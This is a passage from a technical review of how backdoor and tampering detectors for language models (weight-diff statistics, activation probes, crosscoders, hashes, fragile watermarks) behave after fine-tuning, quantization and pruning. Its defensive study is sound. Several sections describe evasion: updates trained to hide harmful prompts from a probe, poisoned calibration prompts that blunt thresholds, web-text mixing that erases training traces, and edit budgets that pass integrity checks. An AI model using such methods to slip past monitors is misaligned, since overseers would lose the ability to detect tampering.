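Bulut also examined the language model's seven false alarms on plain clean updates and five more from 640 clean updates trained on data that contained ".invalid" addresses for legitimate reasons. In 11 of the 12 cases, the language model interpreted the update as replacing part of a web address, usually with an unrelated word such as "root" or "list". Five of the first seven false alarms recurred when Bulut changed the instructions. Most of these errors therefore came from chance patterns in the weights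 rather than randomness in how the language model interpreted them, so running the same review twice would not remove them.

The 640 updates were meant to test whether harmless training on suspicious words causes false alarms. The test was easy, because the word "invalid" appeared in the summaries of only 2 of 736 such updates. The base model could already write these addresses when asked, so it had little to learn from the extra examples.

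The stated purpose of the fine-tuning mattered much more than any threshold. The language model almost stopped flagging the redirect once the brief permitted it. It flagged 6 of the 320 clean updates under that brief, so the permission did not cause more false alarms elsewhere. It flagged none of the 16 updates with harmless hidden rules, such as renaming a variable when a certain phrase appears, under the original brief, while the word-based script flagged three.

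The language model flagged none of 48 clean LoRA adapters, but this false-alarm rate of zero was misleading because the model also flagged none of 48 adapters with working backdoors. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the part of the summary covering the last feed-forward block was empty. When the same language model received a comparison of the models' output probabilities instead of the summary, it flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one clean one.

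*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) monitors individual prompts by checking how each one activates the strongest directions of the weight difference. According to Khilar, it flags 56–100% of prompts that contain a trigger, with false alarms on at most 1% of the rest. These rates are per prompt, not per model, so a system that handles 100,000 harmless prompts a day could raise up to 1,000 false alarms. The method can only detect behaviour that occurs in the data used to calibrate it. When Zhong and Raghunathan did not subtract the base model, results varied widely between models, which fits Khilar's finding that raw measurements mostly reflect the base.

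### What rounding and pruning would do to these statistics

None of the experiments above tested compression by rounding or pruning a clean fine-tune and then recomputing its score, so the effects below are inferences from the definitions and from the sizes estimated earlier.

The statistics for a separate adapter file use only the adapter's own matrices, so quantizing the base model doesn't change them. Rounding the adapter to 8 bits would add an error of about 1% to each of its two factors and raise the size of the update by about 0.01%. At 4 bits, an error of 12% in each factor would raise it by about 1.4%, enough to move Lelle's average clean adapter from 1.043 to 1.058, above the threshold of 1.052. Zeroing the smaller half of the weights in both factors would shrink the update by about 7%, so even the highest poisoned value, 1.119, would fall to 1.04 and pass.

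When a team merges an adapter into the model and quantizes the result, rounding error becomes part of the weight difference. This would probably cause false alarms with Khilar's token scores. Eight-bit rounding moves the weights about ten times as far as Khilar's fine-tuning did. It disturbs all tokens about equally, so σ would rise roughly tenfold for a typical token. If clean fine-tunes normally vary by 20% around their average, a typical token's z-score would be about 45.

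The rescaling that fixed the learning-rate problem would not help much here. Shrinking the whole difference to the usual size would shrink the trained part to about a tenth of its original size, which could hide a real trigger. The result would be mostly noise, which lacks the change that clean fine-tunes share. Subtracting a clean reference model would therefore leave nearly all of the reference's shared change in the result, as it does for an untrained layer. A detector could still flag a clean model, and a backdoored one could become harder to interpret.

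Quantizing the reference models in the same way should help, but only partly. With a common step size, most weights would round to the same value in both models, but any weight that training had pushed across a rounding boundary would differ by a whole step. By the earlier estimates, two 8-bit fine-tunes would still differ by about 0.6% of the weights' size, roughly four times as much as the full-precision originals.

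Tanveer's row test would very likely flag a rounded model as well. With one scale per matrix, rounding errors have almost the same length in every row, but converting them to z-scores magnifies the small differences. In a matrix of 3,000 rows, about four would have z-scores above 3 by chance. An edit to one row would also be harder to detect if it were smaller than the rounding error.

Removing neurons has a stranger effect on that test. Suppose a pruner zeroes a share p of a matrix's rows, all of similar length, and changes nothing else. The z-score of each zeroed row is

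√((1 − p) / p),

which is about 10 when 1% of the rows go and exactly 3 when 10% go. The test would flag light pruning but pass a model that had lost more than a tenth of its neurons.

If an auditor computed the statistics that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use on the full weight difference, rounding and pruning would shift them in different directions. Rounding spreads the change over many directions, which lowers E and raises H and so makes a poisoned model look cleaner. Zeroing scattered small weights mostly affects the kurtosis. The removed values are spread almost evenly over a narrow range around zero, so if pruning removes a share p of the weights and nothing else changes, the kurtosis is about 1.8/p. Pruning 1% of the weights therefore gives a kurtosis of about 180, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, which is far outside what a detector would have seen in unpruned adapters.

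Bulut's summary would probably fill with random words, because rounding error can dominate even the strongest directions of a light fine-tune. Few of those words would appear in the summaries of full-precision reference models, so they would look unusual. The script that searches web addresses for unfamiliar words would probably raise more false alarms as a result. A language model might filter out the words as noise, but it could easily filter out the sign of a real backdoor too.

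## Can activations tell harmless change from tampering?

Ordinary fine-tuning can greatly increase an activation monitor's false alarms while barely affecting its ability to rank suspicious inputs above harmless ones. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a worst case in which a monitor set to flag 1% of harmless prompts flagged 15% of them after an instruction-tuned version replaced the base model.

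Monitors of this kind run alongside a model and flag individual inputs, so their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs flagged, not the share of harmless models. Model diffing usually lists words, features or topics that differ between two models, and an auditor has to decide whether the differences indicate tampering.

### Scores and thresholds

A linear probe is the simplest monitor. It reads the vector of activations h at one layer and computes

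s = w · h + b,

where training on labelled examples has fixed the weights w and the offset b. The monitor flags an input if s reaches a threshold T. Only movement along the direction of w changes the score. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a random error typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so rounding noise should hardly affect a probe.

A distance-based monitor needs no examples of attacks. It records the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the activations on clean inputs, then scores each new input by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

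D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

This measures how far h lies from the clean mean, relative to the normal variation in each direction. A small deviation can produce a high score in a direction where clean inputs hardly vary.

Noise affects this score much more than it affects a probe, because D² adds up deviations in every direction. Suppose clean activations vary in 100 independent Gaussian directions and the threshold is the 95th percentile of clean scores. If a transformation adds random noise half as large as the normal variation in each direction, scores rise by a quarter on average and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 50%. The same relative amount of noise in a single probe score would raise the probe's false-alarm rate only to about 7%.

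STRIP, the image-blending test described earlier, measures a classifier's confidence by the entropy of its output probabilities,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

With ten classes, the entropy H is 2.30 if the probabilities are equal and 0.31 if one class gets 95% and the others share the rest equally. STRIP flags inputs whose average entropy falls below a threshold, such as the 5th percentile for clean inputs. Fine-tuning that makes a model more confident lowers entropy and would cause false alarms, while compression that makes it less confident raises entropy and would cause misses. Pandey and Ye's test can't confirm this, because STRIP missed their backdoors even at full precision.

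All these monitors can fail in the same way when the threshold comes from the original model and the scores then move. Suppose clean scores are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the threshold is their 95th percentile, μ + 1.645σ. If a transformation raises the mean by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.145σ above the new mean, and 12.6% of clean inputs exceed it. In general, the new false-alarm rate is

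1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁),

where μ₁ and σ₁ describe the clean scores after the transformation and Φ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution. The table also assumes that inputs containing a trigger score 2σ higher than clean ones on average, with the same spread.

| Change in all scores | Clean inputs flagged | Triggered inputs flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| Mean rises by 0.5σ | 13% | 80% | 0.92 |
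| Mean falls by 0.5σ | 1.6% | 44% | 0.92 |
| Spread grows by 20% | 8.5% | 62% | 0.88 |

AUC measures only how well the monitor ranks inputs, so it stays the same when every score shifts equally. At a fixed threshold, however, an upward shift causes more false alarms and a downward shift causes more misses. The half-σ rise increases false alarms proportionally more at stricter thresholds, multiplying a 5% false-alarm rate by 2.5 and a 1% rate by 3.4.

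In practice, a detector's threshold can be wrong even before anyone transforms the model. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for backdoor triggers in LoRA adapters. An adapter compresses a layer's input into a few numbers, and they found that triggers cause large spikes in those numbers at a few tokens. Their monitor measures the spikes at the 5% of adapter locations that vary least on clean prompts and averages them into one score. The threshold is three standard deviations above the median clean score, with the standard deviation estimated from the median absolute deviation. If clean scores were Gaussian, this threshold would reject about 0.13% of clean prompts.

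The monitor rejected 3.4% of 12,475 clean prompts, about 25 times as many as the Gaussian estimate predicted, so that estimate is a poor guide to its false alarms. For adapters on Llama 2, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 7.3%, depending on the backdoor task and the clean prompts paired with it. The monitor may still be useful, since it caught 98.5% of prompts with triggers.

The small calibration set probably explains part of the gap. Obidov and colleagues used the same 40 general instructions to choose the steadiest locations and to set the threshold. Some locations will look steady on those 40 prompts by luck and vary more on others. All 75 adapters in the test contained backdoors, so the 3.4% was measured on clean prompts in backdoored models and may not hold for clean adapters.

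### Neurons that never fire

The detector version of Fine-Pruning, described earlier, flags a network in which too many neurons stay silent on clean data. A common type of neuron computes

a = max(0, w · x + b).

Pruning by masking sets a neuron's weights w and bias b to zero but leaves the neuron in place, so it outputs zero on any clean data the auditor uses. In a layer of 512 neurons, one masked neuron is 0.2% of the total, which is above Pandey and Ye's limit of 0.1%.

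A masked neuron can't carry a backdoor, because it has no incoming weights and so can't fire when the trigger appears. An auditor can therefore avoid this false alarm by excluding neurons whose incoming weights and bias are all zero before counting the silent ones.

Other ways of compressing a network affect the count of silent neurons differently. If the software deletes the neurons, they can't be counted, and a backdoor that uses the remaining neurons could go undetected. If it zeroes a neuron's weights but leaves a positive bias, the neuron outputs the same positive number for every input, so it doesn't count as silent even though it carries no information. Zeroing scattered weights will rarely silence a neuron with hundreds of inputs. Quantizing activations could round the outputs of weakly active neurons to zero, which would raise the count in an unpruned network.

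### Probes after fine-tuning

The most detailed measurements of false alarms after a model update come from probes that detect harmful requests, not backdoors. Shire and Kim trained such probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. The table shows five of their 18 comparisons.

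| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, before and after preference training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

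(The first ratio is an average over many random splits of the prompts, so it differs slightly from 15.12% divided by 1.01%, the average rates after and before.)

The last update had the opposite effect from the first. It nearly eliminated false alarms but also halved the share of harmful prompts the probe caught. A team might see this as an improvement if it checked only false alarms. Checking only AUC would hide the problem with either update.

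The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons that started from a base model. In a second group of nine, mostly updates to models that were already instruction-trained, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the contrast doesn't prove that later updates are safer.

Most of the changes follow the pattern in the Gaussian example. If only the mean of Mistral's scores had moved, a rise of about 1.3 standard deviations would explain the jump from 1% to 15%. Shire and Kim adjusted the original scores to have the new mean and spread, then counted how many crossed the threshold. The change calculated this way was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 57 of 63 cases, compared with 46 when they adjusted only the mean. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it can only explain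 a change after it has happened.

The choice of training data can matter more than the number of training steps. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 steps, the false alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target with general instructions and 21 times with safety data. After 100 steps, the figures were 1.4 and 10.5. The safety training appears to have moved the activations for harmless prompts towards the side of the probe that signals harm. This shift could explain why making a model safer causes a safety monitor to raise more alarms, though each result comes from a single training run.

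False alarms increase most on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. At one middle layer of Mistral-7B, the probe flagged 5% of prompts in one test set of this kind before instruction tuning and 48% after.

Resetting the threshold largely fixes this problem. When Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold, the false-alarm rate returned to within about 2% of its target. However, the stored prompts have to be trustworthy. Replacing ten of them with high-scoring harmful prompts raised the new threshold so much that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

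An attacker who controls the update can also make tampering look like a harmless change. Shire and Kim trained 30 updates to hide one category of harmful prompts from the probe while otherwise imitating a harmless fine-tune. All 30 kept the overall false-alarm rate within a factor of 1.5 of that fine-tune's. For one of three categories, three of the five stronger attacks reduced detection by at least ten percentage points without triggering checks on AUC or the estimated false-alarm rate. Testing the probe on a separate set of labelled harmful prompts exposed all three attacks.

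### Probes after quantization, pruning and distillation

Quantization seems to affect a probe's rankings much less than fine-tuning does. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four tasks on two language models after each of twelve kinds of update. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 16 of 840 tests on quantized models (1.9%), compared with 43% of tests after LoRA fine-tuning and 54% after QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a 4-bit model. This fits the geometric argument that random rounding errors rarely line up with a probe's direction.

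In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) also found that probes deteriorated more after refusal training than after quantization alone. They proposed a probe that uses the angles between an input's activations and those of a fixed set of example prompts. It deteriorated less after updates than a standard probe did.

These studies don't establish how many harmless inputs would cross an old threshold after quantization. Duan reports changes in AUC and in detection at fixed false-alarm rates, and both can stay high after scores shift. In a simulation in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026), moving every score by the same amount left AUC unchanged but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55%. Varshney considers such shifts plausible after quantization because some quantizers add a constant offset.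 Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17–37% of the loss when the signal itself weakened.

The available evidence suggests that pruning leads to missed detections. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 submission in which a probe for harmful prompts flagged fewer inputs after 2:4 pruning, which zeroes two of every four weights. Adjusting for the pruned model's new average activations restored most of the lost detections.

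Pruning can also make a model's outputs look tampered with. Obidov and colleagues pruned language models that had a backdoor for answering harmful requests when a trigger was present. After pruning, Llama 3 answered 50.5% of harmful requests without any trigger, up from 2.6%. This isn't a false-alarm rate, because the models were backdoored. But if pruning weakens refusals as much in a clean model, an auditor could easily suspect that somebody had removed its safety training.

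Distillation can shift activations a lot without much changing how well a probe ranks prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to instruction-tuned versions and versions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17–35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

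If nothing else changed, a rotation of angle θ would leave a probe with cos θ of the separation between the two groups. For the distilled models, that would be 82–86%, but the probes kept 88–98%. The probes also flagged 29–42% of a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Shire and Kim note that Tsatsos's transferred probes flagged more such prompts on the distilled models, so a stable AUC could accompany more false alarms here too.

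Each of these students started as the base model on which Tsatsos had trained the probe, and was then trained on text the teacher had generated. The results therefore support reusing a detector built on the student's own base model, but not moving one from the teacher to the student, since even the order of the neurons may differ between the two.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace so strong that another language model can work out what the training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer:

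δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original).

Averaging removes most differences specific to one text and keeps whatever the fine-tuned model adds everywhere. The average, δ, is then read in two ways. Patchscope, an existing technique, inserts δ into a short prompt and records which tokens the model predicts. Steering adds a scaled-up δ to the model's activations while it generates text.

For a model trained on false claims about baking cakes, Patchscope returned words such as "Culinary". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a cake-baking method instead.

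The tests covered 33 specially trained models, based on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A language-model agent received the activation results, could ask the models five questions and then had to describe the training. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases and got most of the specific details right in 30%. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation results managed 39% and 1%. The traces remained readable even when the comparison was with the base model from before chat training, so this method depends less on the choice of reference model than comparing outputs does.

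A readable trace shows what somebody trained the model on, but not whether they meant harm. Among the 33 models, those trained to give risky financial advice left traces, but so did those trained to play a word-guessing game and one trained to love cats. A company that fine-tunes a model only on its support documents should expect a trace too, and δ would probably decode to product names and phrases from its help pages. Calling that trace a sign of tampering would be a false alarm. The 91% measures how well the agent describes training that certainly took place, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of such false alarms.

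Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document shares a subject, a model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. All three models tested then did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of them did better on ordinary text.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the trace that narrow training leaves in activations. Researchers kept 40,000 narrow training documents and added varying amounts of web text. Even 4,000 extra texts reduced the trace substantially, and in Llama 3.2 1B it fell to the level of an untrained model. With 40,000 extra texts, the agent's average grade never exceeded the grade for naming the general topic. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, most clearly in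 Llama.

An attacker could use the same recipe to hide malicious training, so a missing trace is weak evidence that a model is safe. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, also left little or no trace. The method is therefore most likely to give a readable result when a harmless team trains on a narrow dataset and has no reason to hide it.

### Features that only look new

A crosscoder is meant to show which features two models share and which exist in only one of them. It learns a single dictionary of features for both models and approximates their activations as

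h_A ≈ Σ fⱼ aⱼ and h_B ≈ Σ fⱼ bⱼ.

Here fⱼ is how strongly feature j is active on an input, and aⱼ and bⱼ are the vectors that represent it in models A and B. If model A is the original and aⱼ is close to zero, feature j appears in the crosscoder to be new in model B. An auditor looking for tampering would naturally examine such features first.

Many features reported as new may not be, because of how the standard version learns. As well as reducing the approximation error, it tries to reduce the penalty

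λ · Σ fⱼ (‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖),

which encourages it to use few features at a time. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), an earlier paper led by Minder, describes two errors that this penalty causes.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty sets the crosscoder's vector for a feature in the original model to zero, even though that model uses the feature. Suppose the feature is active with strength 1 and its true vector in the original model has length c. The crosscoder learns the length a that minimises (c − a)² + λa, which is a = c − λ/2, or zero if c is less than λ/2. A feature that is weak in the original model and strong in the fine-tuned one would then look entirely new.

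In latent decoupling, the crosscoder learns one shared feature twice, once for each model. The penalty for the two copies is f‖a‖ + f‖b‖, the same as for a single shared feature, so it doesn't discourage duplication. The fine-tuned model's copy then looks like a feature that fine-tuning added, and the original model's copy looks like one it removed.

The paper found evidence of both errors when it compared a base model with its chat version. The standard crosscoder classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but many of them also helped reconstruct the base model's activations. Some had an exact counterpart among the base-only features, with a cosine similarity of 1.

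The proposed correction, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs. A duplicated feature then counts twice towards that number, and nothing pushes weak vectors towards zero. The features identified as chat-only with this method showed almost no sign of either error. They still come from ordinary chat training, so even a correctly identified new feature isn't evidence of tampering.

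### Training a comparison model to absorb harmless change

Activation-matched fine-tuning is meant to remove the expected differences between two models so that suspicious ones are easier to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so this comparison model should learn the effects of harmless training but not a backdoor. They then score each new prompt by how much the two models' activations still differ, summing 1 minus the cosine similarity across layers.

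The method clearly separated prompts with known triggers from harmless ones. In eight backdoored models, the prompts with triggers scored 7 to 205 standard deviations higher. One of the backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter.

A real auditor doesn't know the trigger, so they have to rely on related prompts also scoring highly. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, covering a wide range of ordinary topics and a few chosen to be close to the triggers. For the Voldemort backdoor, general questions about Harry Potter were a strong clue, scoring about 6 standard deviations above the average group.

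Other clues were no stronger than chance would produce. One backdoor made a model favour redistribution when a government employee asked about policy. The related groups that Haselhorst and colleagues highlight scored between 2.8 and 3.1. The highest of 518 independent Gaussian scores is typically about 3.0, so a clean model would probably also have a group that scores this high. The paper's cutoff is the top 5% of groups, so it selects about 26 groups in any model, clean or not.

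Harmless inputs can also score highly for reasons other than chance. One jailbreak backdoor activates when a prompt sits between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Similar prompts that should not activate it scored 33 standard deviations above the harmless average. Their scores helped locate the backdoor, but a monitor that blocked every high-scoring prompt would have blocked these prompts too.

The choice of comparison model also affects the scores. Haselhorst and colleagues compared two poisoned versions of Llama 2 with Meta's chat version, which wasn't the parent of either. In one of them, the average group differed about 15 times as much as in the Voldemort model, and requests about cyberattacks, chemical weapons and bombs scored highest. They think the pattern is too concentrated to be ordinary variation. But they acknowledge that separately trained chat models refuse different requests,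 and that they have no formal way to distinguish such differences from tampering.

An ordinary release from a well-known company can also produce a strong signal. In a comparison of Alibaba's base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first, with a score of about 5. The same topics didn't stand out in Llama 2. This suggests that something in Qwen's post-training affected those topics, but it can't establish whether anyone intended this. The experiments focused on models with known or suspected unusual behaviour, so they don't provide a false-alarm rate for clean models.

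### Comparing a model with its quantized copy

Minder et al. and Haselhorst et al. applied their methods to fine-tuned models, not quantized ones. The closest available test is Varshney's, which compares a single "refusal direction" in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before and after simulated quantization. This direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones.

The cosine similarity between the original direction and the quantized one was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits, or angles of about 1° and 15°. To interpret such numbers, an auditor has to know how much the estimate varies by chance. With n prompts of each type and d activations, two estimates from separate halves of the data should have an average similarity of about

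1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d,

where ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread of individual activations. For Varshney's 89 prompts of each type, this gives 0.982. The split halves of the 4-bit model had an average similarity of 0.980 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so 0.965 is lower than chance variation would explain. At 8 bits, Varshney detected no movement.

Harmless 4-bit quantization can measurably rotate a direction linked to safety behaviour, so an auditor who treated any significant rotation as tampering would raise a false alarm. This result comes from one small model and covers only weight rounding.

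Quantization can also change individual features. Varshney cites another study by Duan in which 7-bit quantization degraded 18.7% of the active features in a dictionary like a crosscoder's, even though the model predicted text slightly better. A crosscoder trained on a model and its quantized copy might show some of those features as lost or new.

Minder and colleagues' averaging method would probably find a nonzero δ in a quantized copy. Rounding errors don't change after the model is quantized, so they shift the average activation instead of cancelling out over 10,000 texts. That shift should have no consistent subject, so Patchscope would likely return unrelated words. An agent told to describe the training might still invent an explanation for them.

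Activation matching looks better suited to quantization. If only the weights are rounded, a 16-bit comparison model can represent almost exactly the same values, so training could in principle remove the whole difference between the two models. But the comparison model would have to learn those values from ordinary prompts, and it could fail to reproduce rounding errors that affect only rare inputs. Those inputs would then stand out just as a backdoor's trigger does.

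## What does a failed integrity check prove?

A failed integrity check proves that something differs from the approved version, but it does not show what caused the difference. Some checks compare the bytes of a file and others compare the answers of a remote service, and several can fail even when the model's weights have not changed.

### Hashes and signatures

A mismatch in a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 proves that the bytes differ, but the weights may still be the same. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, found two examples in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. When its quantizer uses a file of calibration statistics, it writes that file's path into the model, so two people who keep the file in different folders get different hashes. In two 8-bit models, ARM and x86 processors stored different codes for blocks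 of weights that were all zero, although both codes stand for zero.

Two honest people who quantize the same file can also get slightly different weights. For each block of weights, llama.cpp's main 4-bit and 5-bit methods try several scales and keep the one with the smallest error. Some processors can compute a·b + c in a single step that rounds once instead of twice, and the compiler decides whether to use it. When two scales are almost tied, this difference in rounding can change which one is kept, and therefore the stored weights.

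Liu and Tsai quantized one model into four formats on an ARM and an x86 machine with default settings, and three of the four files differed between the machines. Switching off the single-step calculation made all four match across the machines. The change raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, within the measurement error. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made switching it off the default.

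A digital signature links a file's hash to the holder of a signing key. Sigstore's model-signing tool and NVIDIA's NGC catalogue both sign a list of the released files' hashes. A valid signature proves that the file is the one the key holder signed, but a publisher can sign a backdoored file. Many people run quantized copies made by someone else, which the original developer's signature doesn't cover. If the person who quantized the model signs the copy, that signature proves who released it but not that it was made faithfully from the developer's weights.

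Several record formats describe more of a model's history. One, proposed in a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, includes hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool, and a permitted error for each layer. CycloneDX's ML-BOM lists a model's components. SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built, has general fields that could hold further details.

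None of the specifications that Liu and Tsai examined requires publishers to tie the calibration statistics to the quantized file or to describe the compiler and processor well enough for someone else to repeat the quantization. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, llama.cpp's file format. Only 19 named the llama.cpp release in their description, and none named the compiler, processor type or rounding setting. An auditor who quantizes the developer's weights and gets a different hash therefore can't tell from the mismatch whether the publisher tampered with the model or used a different compiler.

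### Watermarks that are meant to break

Checking a hash requires access to the model file, which customers of a cloud service don't have, and a mismatch doesn't show which weights changed. Fragile watermarks are meant to solve one or both problems. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) divides watermark checks into white-box ones, which read the weights, and black-box ones, which need only the model's answers.

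*Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that hides check bits inside a network's weights. Each weight has 32 bits, and the scheme overwrites the last 20, which affect its value least. Some of the new bits depend on another weight, chosen in a secret order. The last nine hold the remainder when the number formed by the other 23 bits is divided by 512. A random change to one weight would pass both checks about one time in a million. The scheme can also locate altered weights and repair some of them.

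Converting the model to bfloat16 would break this watermark almost everywhere, because bfloat16 keeps only the first 16 bits of each weight. A model already published in that format has no room for 20 check bits. The watermark also alters the model it protects. Overwriting the last 20 bits changes the weights by about 3%, by the same kind of estimate as for rounding. This is a larger change than typical 8-bit quantization makes. In ResNet50, an image classifier, the watermark cut accuracy from 73.9% to 58.3%. Gao, Yin and colleagues recovered the accuracy by adjusting one more bit in some of the weights. An auditor who compared the protected model with the unmarked original would find a large difference that the owner had introduced on purpose.

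Black-box schemes use test inputs that the model can barely classify. Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, trained an image generator to produce 100 such images. For one of them, the classifier gave its top class a probability of 24.5% and five others between 14.6% and 14.9%. A slight change in the weights can change the top class. The owner records the original labels and, if even one later differs, concludes that somebody has modified the model. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of several classifiers on data that included backdoor examples, on average 23–56% of the labels stayed the same, except at the weakest generator setting, where none changed.

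A picture near the boundary between two classes changes its label only if the boundary moves past it, and the boundary could equally move away from it. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses pairs of nearly identical pictures, one on each side of the boundary, so that a shift in either direction should change the label of one of them. The table shows the share of 150 pairs in which at least one label changed.

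| Modification | ResNet18, small photographs | VGG16, traffic signs | ResNet152, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a backdoor | 99.6% | 92.6% | 99.2% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 97.6% | 99.99% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 10⁻⁸ | 99.6% | 51.4% | 91.8% |
| 8-bit quantization | 44.7% | 79.3% | 49.3% |

These are shares of pairs, not of models. Quantization changed 67, 119 and 74 of the 150 pairs in the three models, so a rule that reacts to any changed label would flag all three. On 150 ordinary validation pictures, quantization changed at most one label per model. The check therefore failed on models that labelled ordinary pictures almost exactly as before.

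In these three models, an auditor could tell quantization from the backdoor by counting changed pairs, but could not tell the backdoor from fine-tuning, which changed at least as many pairs at the same learning rate. Any real movement of the boundary should change one picture of each pair, so the design predicts higher counts for quantization than were found. Gao, Tang and colleagues only partly explain this gap, so these counts are a poor basis for a threshold on other models.

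Researchers who study fragile watermarks count these alarms as successes. Gao, Cheng and Yin call sensitivity the most important measure of a fragile watermark and note that researchers often test it by fine-tuning, pruning or quantizing the model, as well as by planting backdoors. A high detection rate in these studies can therefore consist largely of alarms that an auditor looking for attacks would call false.

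### What a tolerance lets through

Semi-fragile watermarks are meant to survive ordinary processing but break when somebody tampers with the model. In *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) create test inputs that the model labels the same way after harmless changes but not after malicious ones. They report detecting malicious tampering with up to 100% accuracy, and tolerating fine-tuning, pruning and quantization with above 75% accuracy. If the second figure is the share of harmless changes that the method accepts, up to a quarter could still cause false alarms. The method may also miss some tampering, since 100% is its best result.

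*Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication and tampering localization* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related scheme that also locates the tampering within the model, with an average accuracy above 99.42%. That figure measures how well the scheme locates an edit, so it isn't evidence that harmless models rarely fail the check.

The size of a change can't be the only criterion for accepting it. Any limit loose enough to allow 8-bit quantization would also allow fine-tuning as light as Khilar's, which can install a working backdoor, and probably Tanveer's small edit to Phi-2.

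A semi-fragile scheme has to react to the kind of change as well as its size, so its designer must decide in advance which changes count as harmless. Gao, Cheng and Yin identify this as the main weakness of the first semi-fragile scheme, because it is hard to choose settings that separate harmless from malicious changes in different situations. Fine-tuning is the hardest case because harmless and malicious fine-tuning use the same procedure.

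Liu and Tsai compared untampered 4-bit copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, made with different compilers, processors and calibration settings, to find how much difference an integrity check has to tolerate. Across five pairs of copies, between 0.018% and 0.19% of the weights differed by more than a tenth of the standard deviation of their matrix. A verifier who doesn't know how the publisher built the file has to accept all of these differences, so the threshold for the share of differing weights can't be lower than 0.19%.

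That threshold guarantees no false alarms on the five pairs, and the check also raised none on one further published model. It caught every model in which random edits had altered at least 0.2% of the 4-bit weights. Each edit moves a weight to the next permitted value, typically by 0.27σ. However, an attacker could make about two million random edits among the model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights without setting off the check. A verifier who knows which two builds to compare can set a lower threshold, but about 200,000 edits would still go undetected.

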